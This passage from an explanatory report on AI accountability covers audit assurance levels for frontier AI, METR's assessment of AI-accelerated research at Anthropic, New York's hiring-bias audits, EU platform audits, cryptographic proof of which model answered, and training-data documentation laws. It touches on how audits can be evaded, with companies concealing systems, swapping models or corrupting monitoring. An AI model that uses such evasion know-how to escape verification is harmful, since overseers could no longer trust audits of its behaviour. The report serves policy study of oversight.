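| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Standard tests of one system revealed no dangerous ability | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
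| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals, test logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews across several departments | The company ran its tests as it described and followed its own rules before this release | Problems in areas she did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
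| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it has been trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 now for frontier AI in general, and want the most advanced companies to move to level 2 soon. In January 2026, they described level 1 as the peak of current practice and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2, and that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They connect level 4 with arms control because governments that distrust each other might need it to verify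 an agreement on AI.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate audit of one system can give a false picture of the company. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled, even though employees use a more capable version with fewer restrictions. The risk may also change after the audit if the company gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter, even though the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions its conclusions depend on and to lapse when those conditions change.

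They also concede that nobody has yet agreed on detailed enough criteria for auditing frontier AI, so two competent auditors could see the same evidence and disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply criteria fixed in advance, taken from regulation, industry standards and the company's own commitments. A group of evaluation organisations has published a first standard, AEF-1, but it mostly covers the terms of an audit, such as access, conflicts of interest and the auditor's freedom to choose her methods, and doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

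One proposal for protecting confidential information is to give the full report to boards, and in some cases regulators, and publish a redacted version. Secure hardware may also help. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using it to hide the company's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's test from the company, though only on small systems that were not in use.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

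A company can reveal much to auditors while the public sees little of it, as happened in an audit in autumn 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews.

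*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training measurements, computing use, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The assessment resembled level 2 in length and access, but METR was answering one question about the company, not auditing its overall safety.

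METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval understates the uncertainty, because other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

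METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Readers therefore know what kind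 of evidence they lack, but they have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The same access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not false, but someone who read only that version could not have known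 how close the figure was to two.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February. Its May review (METR, 2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew on a survey whose sample size and questions had weaknesses.

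METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job at the company and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But even an unpaid auditor depends on the company for access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. The plan also included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped it before METR had reached a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal without good justification against the company, as financial auditors do.

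Anthropic widened METR's access in October, while the assessment was still under way. It gave six METR employees workspace and access to internal tools but kept its authority to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the full assessment, using a legal power that no private auditor has.

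### New York City's compulsory bias audits

Anthropic volunteered for its assessment, but New York City requires some employers to have audits under Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also post the results and tell candidates about the tool, or face civil penalties (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

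The auditor has to compute impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. The ratios must cover men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median for all candidates. The employer must publish the rates and ratios, the number of candidates, and the source of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although discrimination law would still apply.

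Using the median can hide a large gap. Suppose a tool scores 800 candidates from group A and 200 from group B, and the employer interviews the 100 with the highest scores.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 800 | 200 | |
| Scored above the median | 416 (52%) | 84 (42%) | 0.81 |
| Interviewed | 88 (11%) | 12 (6%) | 0.55 |

The auditor would publish 0.81, which is just above the four-fifths threshold, even though members of group B were little more than half as likely to get an interview. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the use of impact ratios, data quality and the choice of groups among the matters other cities should consider before copying the law. They work for an auditing company that sells software for these audits, so they know the practical problems but also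 have a commercial interest.

The law's scope has caused more trouble than the calculations it requires. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the start of the law's definition of a covered tool, which includes "any computational process" derived from machine learning, statistics or similar methods. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer is the first to decide whether its tool meets this test, and it does not have to report its decision. If a manager says that interviews count for more than the score, the employer can conclude that the law does not apply.

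For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider cannot tell whether each of the others broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that its tool fell outside the definition, a situation the researchers called "null compliance". Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had more reason to decide that the law did not cover them.

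A public authority with power to demand records could have settled many of these cases. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law during its first two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed its tool nor posted an audit, which is how the most serious violations would look from outside.

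The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His 13 recommendations would have the department look for violations more actively, and DCI Consulting reports that the department has committed to adopting most of them. If it does, more employers may publish audits. However, the definition would stay the same, so an employer could still avoid the duty by giving the tool's score slightly less weight than another criterion.

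### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives companies less discretion. The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, and each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform must give auditors access to relevant data and premises. The auditors issue an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, they recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not.

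The EU audits are harder to avoid than New York's, but they require more judgement. Where a New York auditor calculates a ratio, an EU auditor has to decide, among other things, whether a platform has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to public debate. Two auditors could easily disagree about that. Platforms also choose their own auditors, although the law forbids fees that depend on the result, bars auditors who have recently sold the platform other services, and limits how many years an auditor may work for the same platform.

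### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if her fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company, to wait before moving between auditing and industry, and to disclose their financial ties. Audit firms should also avoid relying heavily on one client. In other industries the limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but that may be impractical where only a few companies buy audits. Because the field is small, strict rules could also exclude many of the people who understand frontier AI, since they own shares in the companies that make it. Brundage and colleagues would let shareholders who disclose their shares assist in an audit but not lead it.

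Someone other than the developer could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues mention insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But there is little evidence on how well these funding arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues do not yet recommend one.

Some of the best evidence comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These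 auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment does not show how much payment mattered by itself. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of emissions than an assessment of a company's safety culture.

Auditors may need oversight too. Brundage and colleagues propose a body like the one that oversees US accounting firms, with power to set standards, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could examine confidential evidence without publishing it, which would give the public a second opinion in cases like METR's.

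### Proving which model answered

Even an honest and thorough audit is of little use to customers if the company then runs a different model. Brundage and colleagues report that AI providers have switched to weaker or compressed versions of a model when demand was high, without telling evaluators. One remedy is to compare statistical patterns in the deployed model's outputs with those of the audited model. This takes little compute, but it can only indicate whether a switch is likely. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a stronger method, for which the company and its academic partners have built a prototype called FlashProve.

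The company first publishes a commitment, which is a short code computed from the model's weights. It cannot feasibly find different weights that fit the same code, and nobody can recover the weights from it. The auditor checks that the code matches the model she examined. When a customer later uses the model, the company's computers also produce a proof, called a zkSNARK, that the committed weights gave this output for the customer's input. The customer's computer can check the proof without seeing the weights, so the customer doesn't have to take the company's word about which model it ran.

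The proofs are expensive. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. If that applied to the whole cost, proving a response that normally costs one cent would add 70 to 95 cents. A company could instead prove a random sample. Suppose it secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its responses. An auditor who demanded proofs for 60 randomly chosen responses would have about a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95), provided the company learned which responses were chosen only after sending them. On the same cost assumption, proving one response in every hundred would still add 70 to 95% to the total cost.

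A valid proof shows only that a particular model produced a particular response, not that the model is safe or the audit was good. It also covers only what the company included in the commitment. If the lender committed to its credit model and later raised the cut-off, it would refuse more applicants, but every score would still come with a valid proof. To detect the change, the auditor would need either a commitment that included the cut-off or the lender's decision records.

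## Describing the data a system learned from

Decision records show what the lender's model did. A description of the past loans it was trained on can explain some of that behaviour, because training adjusts a model until it reproduces patterns in the examples. If past borrowers with three missed payments usually defaulted, the model will give poor scores to new applicants with three missed payments.

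Systems also reproduce unwanted patterns in the data they learn from. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) notes that Amazon dropped a hiring system that had amplified the technology industry's gender bias. In another of the paper's examples, a program that learned word meanings from news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

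Labels, the recorded answers that a model learns to predict, can also be misleading. Suppose the lender's staff used to phone late payers in group A shortly before the deadline for recording a default, but did not phone those in group B. More group A borrowers would have paid in time, and the model would learn that group B is riskier. A label can also measure the wrong thing. The health-care model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied learned to predict cost instead of illness.

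Omissions from the training data are harder to notice. A model trained on data without mortgages will still produce a score for a mortgage applicant, and the score will look like any other.

### What goes into a datasheet

Manufacturers of electronic components supply a sheet with each part that covers its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar datasheet for datasets, with more than fifty questions in seven groups that roughly follow the stages of a dataset's life. They want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while plans can still change, and to answer them as they work.

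The motivation questions cover why someone created the dataset, who did the work and who paid. If the lender's marketing department had assembled the loan records to find customers for a credit card, it might have left out everyone who had asked not to receive advertising.

In the composition group, one of the longest, creators explain what each record represents, how many there are, what the labels mean, and whether the records are a sample of a larger set and, if so, representative of it. They also list missing information and known errors. For data about people, they give the size of any subpopulations they have identified and say whether a reader could identify individuals and whether the data include sensitive facts such as health or ethnicity.

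In answering the collection questions, creators state whether the data was observed directly, reported by people or inferred by a program. An income figure from a payslip deserves more trust than one an applicant typed into a form. Creators also give the dates, the sampling method, how much the people who gathered the data were paid, and whether the people in the data knew about the collection, consented to it and could later withdraw consent.

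In the section on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling, creators describe what they did to the raw data and whether they kept a copy. Gebru and colleagues give the example of text reduced to a "bag of words", a count of each word. These counts are useless for any task that depends on word order. At the lender, a clerk who deleted every record without a monthly income would have removed many people with irregular work.

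The last three groups cover the finished dataset's use, distribution and maintenance. Creators describe past uses and tasks to avoid, then licences and other restrictions on distribution. They also say whom to contact, how they will publish corrections, and how long they may keep data about people.

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions after trying them on product teams at two large technology companies. Teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them among the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about compliance with factual questions that staff can answer without making legal judgements. They worded all the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they oppose automating the process because they want creators to think about their answers.

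A datasheet takes time to write, and its creators cannot foresee every use. Gebru and colleagues also state that it is not proof of what a dataset contains. Even the documentation of famous datasets can be wrong. Researchers have often tested fairness methods on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loans from the 1970s, using a column that supposedly gave each borrower's sex and marital status. Grömping (2019) found in *South German Credit Data* that the published key to the codes was wrong. One code covered single men as well as women who were or had been married, so anyone who had used the column to compare men with women had compared the wrong groups.

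Other formats fill gaps in the datasheet. Bender and Friedman's data statements (2018) describe the language variety in a language dataset, the speakers and the people who labelled the text. These details matter because an annotator who does not speak a dialect may mark a friendly insult as abuse, and a model trained on those labels will repeat the mistake. The dataset nutrition label, which Holland and colleagues also proposed in 2018, adds statistics, as *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) explains. It gives the distribution of each variable and of variables in combination. The combinations can reveal gaps that do not show up in the counts for single variables. The lender might have thousands of loans to group B and thousands to self-employed people, but only twelve to self-employed people in group B.

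### A data description for the lender

The lender could write a useful description in five entries. In the invented example below, each entry lets readers infer something about the model and leaves something for an auditor to test.

| Entry | What a reader may infer | What someone must still test |
|---|---|---|
| Source: 40,000 personal loans granted in the lender's branches | The model has not learned from online applicants or mortgages | Whether it predicts as well for online applicants |
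| Years: loans granted from 2019 to 2022, each followed for two years | It learned how people repaid under the prices, wages and interest rates of that time | Whether its predictions hold for recent loans |
| Groups: 84% group A, 16% group B | It had 6,400 examples from group B, so patterns found only in that group are less certain | The error rates in each group |
| Default: a payment 90 days overdue within two years | The score does not cover later defaults or the amount of money lost | Whether staff recorded and chased late payments in the same way for everyone |
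| Missing outcomes: 30,000 refused applicants have no repayment record | The model can only extrapolate to people like them | How many of them would have repaid |

The missing outcomes deserve the most attention, because a model can learn a misleading pattern from accurate records. Suppose loan officers used to refuse self-employed applicants unless they had large savings, but nobody recorded the savings. All the self-employed borrowers in the training data would have large savings, few would have defaulted, and the model would rate self-employed applicants as lower risk even if they had no savings.

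More data of the same sort would repeat the error. The lender could instead grant loans to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would have to bear the losses. If 120 of 600 defaulted, it could estimate the default rate among all such applicants at 20%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 23%. Credit agencies' records would be cheaper, but they would cover only refused applicants who had found a loan elsewhere.

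### Group sizes and error rates

Readers of a data description often look first at the size of each group. A small group is a reason to test the model on that group, but group sizes alone do not determine error rates. In this invented dataset, the groups are equal in size and default equally often. The model refuses everyone whose credit file shows a recent missed payment.

| | Group A | Group B |
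|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Defaulted | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed payment on file, among those who defaulted | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Missed payment on file, among those who repaid | 400 | 1,200 |
| Errors by the model | 800 (8%) | 2,200 (22%) |

The model makes an error when it accepts a borrower who defaults or refuses one who would have repaid. Group B has nearly three times as many errors because its credit files predict repayment less well. Perhaps many people in group B share a few surnames, and the credit agencies mix up their files. Better records would help, but adding another 10,000 borrowers with the same muddled files would not.

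Now suppose the data contain 10,000 borrowers from group A and only 200 from group B, but that a missed payment is equally informative in both groups. The model can learn the rule almost entirely from group A, and it will be wrong about 8% of the time in each group.

Experiments have found that balancing the training data can matter a great deal or fail to help, depending on the task. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to read chest X-rays on data with different proportions of men and women. The models did worse on whichever sex was underrepresented. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, balanced a set of photographs so that each label appeared equally often with men and women. Models trained on these photographs still exaggerated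 the links between labels and gender.

Both teams could draw conclusions about causes because they changed the data, retrained the models and measured the difference. Someone who only reads a description of the data can form a hypothesis about the cause but cannot test it. Even a complete datasheet would not have settled whether the training data or the cameras caused the errors reported in *Gender Shades*.

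### Corpora too large to read

The lender's staff could read 40,000 loan records, but nobody could read all the data used to train a large language model. Developers measure text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and ten trillion tokens of English is roughly 7.5 trillion words. Reading that many words at 250 a minute, without a break, would take one person about 57,000 years. Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, so the people who train a model on it did not write or choose most of the pages.

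Software can describe a training corpus by counting and searching its contents. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) introduced sixteen analyses and applied them to ten corpora used to train popular language models. About half the documents in two of the corpora, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. The researchers also found personal information, toxic language and machine-generated text, much of it previously undocumented.

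To find exact duplicates, a program computes a short code from each document and looks for codes that occur more than once. A model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl. Models that they trained after removing duplicates emitted memorised text about a tenth as often, which confirmed the link between duplication and memorisation.

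Searching can also uncover contamination, where the training data contain questions from a test later used to evaluate the model. *What's In My Big Data?* found contamination in several corpora, including questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reading. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 200 of them appear in the corpus with their answers. A model that answers those 200 from memory and gets 80% of the other 800 right scores 84%, but it would score 80% on new questions. However, the search cannot show that the model memorised the 200, and it will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

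Some counts come from a model and include its errors. If 1% of the pages in a corpus are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag 2.9% of all pages, nearly three times the true share. Counts of web addresses or identical documents do not have this kind of classification error.

Sources and licences are the hardest details to compute because the files often omit them. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced them largely by hand for more than 1,800 text datasets that developers use to refine language models (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). On popular hosting sites, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences the group checked were wrong. Such errors spread easily. If one person forbids commercial use of her dataset and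 another merges it into a larger one without copying the condition, a company may then use the larger dataset in good faith.

Permission also changes over time. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), from the same initiative, studied the instructions that websites publish for crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Within a year, sites had closed off about 5% of all the text in C4, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Anyone who repeated the crawl under the new instructions would get a corpus with fewer professional sources than the existing C4.

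A computed description covers the files someone ran the program on, which may differ from the data a model learned from. Developers usually filter a corpus before training and give some sources extra weight. Half of RedPajama consists of duplicates, for example, but these would matter little to a model whose developer had removed them.

### Describing how two datasets differ

A description of one dataset helps less in judging whether a model will work somewhere new. The lender might want to know how this year's applicants differ from the borrowers of 2019 to 2022. Many statistical tests can detect that two datasets differ, but they return a single number that doesn't show what has changed. In *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025) propose methods that explain the differences in terms people can understand, for tables, text, images and signals such as heart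 recordings.

One simple way to compare a table of training data with newer data is to mix the two and train a small decision tree to predict which dataset each record came from. A lender's tree might show that 85% of the records with an online application and an applicant under 30 are new. The lender then knows which applicants its training data hardly covered, and can test the model on them first.

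If the tree does no better than chance, the applicants have probably changed little in the facts the tree could use. The model may still have become less accurate. After a rise in interest rates, people with the same incomes and debts as before might default more often, and comparing application forms would not reveal it.

### How much of the documentation people complete

Most datasets have much less documentation than these methods allow. The best figures come from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets and describe each dataset on a page called a dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang et al., 2024) analysed 7,433 cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had something in every section that the site suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. This may be because good cards attract users, or because popular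 datasets come from organisations with time to write them.

The gaps are largest in the sections where a reader would look for the causes of a model's faults. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards. About two thirds had at least some content in the sections on what the dataset is and how its files are organised. Only 17% had any content on how it was created, and only 9% had any on considerations for using it. A similar description of the lender's data would list the column names but would not define default or mention the missing outcomes.

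These cards were voluntary, but two laws now require some developers to describe their training data publicly. Neither would apply to the lender's credit model, because one covers general-purpose models and the other covers systems that generate content.

### The European Union's training-content summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who provides a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Providers must follow a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". It has three parts:

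- general information about the provider, the model, and the types and approximate amounts of data;
- sources, with separate entries for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else;
- data processing, which covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Mondaq's *European Commission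 Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that the Commission will not audit the content itself. It can act on complaints and on alerts from a panel of scientists, so an inaccurate summary could stand for a long time if nobody outside the company had reason to doubt it.

Few providers published summaries of their training content before enforcement began. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller providers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They scored each one against 242 criteria and combined the scores into one mark for transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and another for usefulness (whether people can find, understand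 and act on it).

The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the template's question about whether it had trained the model on publicly available data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

Enforcement changed the number of summaries more than their quality. The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. The lab gave its top grades to Pleias, Apertus and other small or open projects. Every OpenAI and Anthropic summary it had graded received a C or C+ for transparency and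 a D+ for usefulness.

The grades call for some caution because the group wants fuller disclosure and marks providers down for leaving out optional details. It does not count sections that do not apply, so a company such as Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, has fewer chances to lose marks. Outsiders also cannot grade accuracy without seeing the data. But the main faults are easy to check. In August, no provider had named the individual websites it crawled, although the template asks for the most relevant domain names.

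### A published summary compared with a datasheet

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dated 2 September, the day before the company put the model on the European market. Comparing it with Gebru and colleagues' questions shows how much detail the template leaves to the provider.

| Topic | What OpenAI disclosed | What a datasheet would add |
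|---|---|---|
| Amount | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | The number of items of each type |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl, and a general description of others | Known errors and duplicates, archived versions of outside sources |
| Websites | Categories, such as research repositories and legal resources | How OpenAI chose among sites, and how well they represent the whole |
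| Languages | Strong English coverage, "substantial representation" of EU languages | The size of each subpopulation that OpenAI had identified |
| People | Users of ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs, and professionals who wrote examples | What workers earned, who consented, and how they could withdraw |
| Uses | Nothing on the suitability of the data | Tasks for which nobody should use the data |

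The size bands are especially uninformative. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000, and the top band has no upper limit. Maynard observes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the bands often group very different models together, and that the answers about sources distinguish providers better.

Suppose a hospital in Malta wants to know whether the model will handle Maltese well. The summary gives it some reason for hope, since Maltese is an official EU language. A datasheet might show that the corpus had a thousand times as much French as Maltese, which would be a reason for doubt. The hospital would have to test the model in either case, but its staff would know from the datasheet where to begin.

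The collection dates are hard to reconcile. OpenAI puts the collection period for crawled data at about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015. In its disclosure under California law, described below, it says that it began collecting data around 2018. The earlier date may cover pages that others had archived, but a reader cannot tell. The collection date affects which version of a web page the model may have learned from.

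The summary is better than a datasheet for some purposes. It gives the name of OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can block it. It also discloses that OpenAI produced synthetic training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, which would help a researcher who suspects that the new model inherited a fault from an older one. The EU designed the template partly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, whereas Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for people who create or choose datasets.

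### California's AB 2013 and the case against it

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems that are available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the details. The law reaches back to systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and exempts some used for security, aviation or national defence. The summary must address twelve topics, among them:

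- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the number and types of data points, for which estimates are enough if a dataset keeps changing;
- whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data;
- how the developer cleaned the data and why, and when it collected them.

Unlike the European template, AB 2013 requires companies to explain how the data serve the system's purpose. But it has no template, so companies can answer in any form. It also has no penalties of its own, so California would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad classes, such as public material and data from partners, so it is even less specific than the company's European summary of one model.

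Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argues that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". It says rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial list of sources. It also argues that the law is too vague and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars California from forcing it to describe how it builds its Grok models.

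California replies that it asks only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), the state regards the summaries as commercial speech because they help consumers choose between products. Governments can regulate commercial speech more freely than other speech. CAIDP, a campaign group, objects on its page about the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, that xAI is claiming material it took from other people as its own secret.

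That last reply is weaker than it sounds, because a company that gathers public facts can still have a valuable secret in its choice of which to gather. California's point about detail is stronger. Knowing that a rival used "publicly available data" helps a competitor very little. But it also helps very little in explaining a model's behaviour, so if the state ever demands summaries detailed enough to be useful, it will face a more serious trade-secret argument.

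On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed, and the appeal court heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so companies still had to comply. Its decision will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, leaving the constitutional questions open.

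### Privacy and copyright

A description of data about people can reveal private facts about them. If the lender published a table of defaults by town, occupation and group, and only one baker in a town belonged to group B, her neighbours could learn that she had failed to repay a loan. The lender can avoid this by merging small categories or leaving out any count below ten, but then the description no longer shows the smallest groups, which may be the ones a model learned least about.

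Privacy can also prevent developers from learning what their data contain. Gebru and colleagues note that finding bias often requires facts such as ethnicity, which the creators of a dataset may have no right to collect. People whose words or photographs came from the web have usually had no chance to supply this information or refuse to. Figures for a whole population can sometimes substitute for individual data. For instance, the creators of an archive of a company's emails might know the demographic makeup of its workforce without knowing which group each person belonged to.

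Copyright holders want the summaries to contain more, but developers complain that the law might require too much. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) criticizes a separate California bill, AB 412, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. The article objects that this information often does not exist, because nearly every photograph, blog post and comment on the web has an owner and no register lists them all. This is a good argument against requiring a list of works, but it does not apply to AB 2013 or the European template, which require developers to list sources, not individual works.

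Developers know which websites they crawled and which copies of public datasets they used. Common Crawl publishes a new collection every month or two, with an index of the pages in each, but the AI Accountability Lab found that most providers name Common Crawl without saying which collection they used. If they did, an illustrator could check the index to see whether the developer had obtained pages from her website. She still could not tell whether the developer had filtered them out before training, or whether the model had learned from copies of her drawings on someone else's site.

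## Overviews of a whole system

A reader needs a system overview as well as a description of the data to learn what the lender uses its model for and how often the model is wrong. The best-known format is the model card, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to publish a one- or two-page card with every trained model they released.

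### The nine sections of a model card

A model card for the lender, with invented entries, might look like this.

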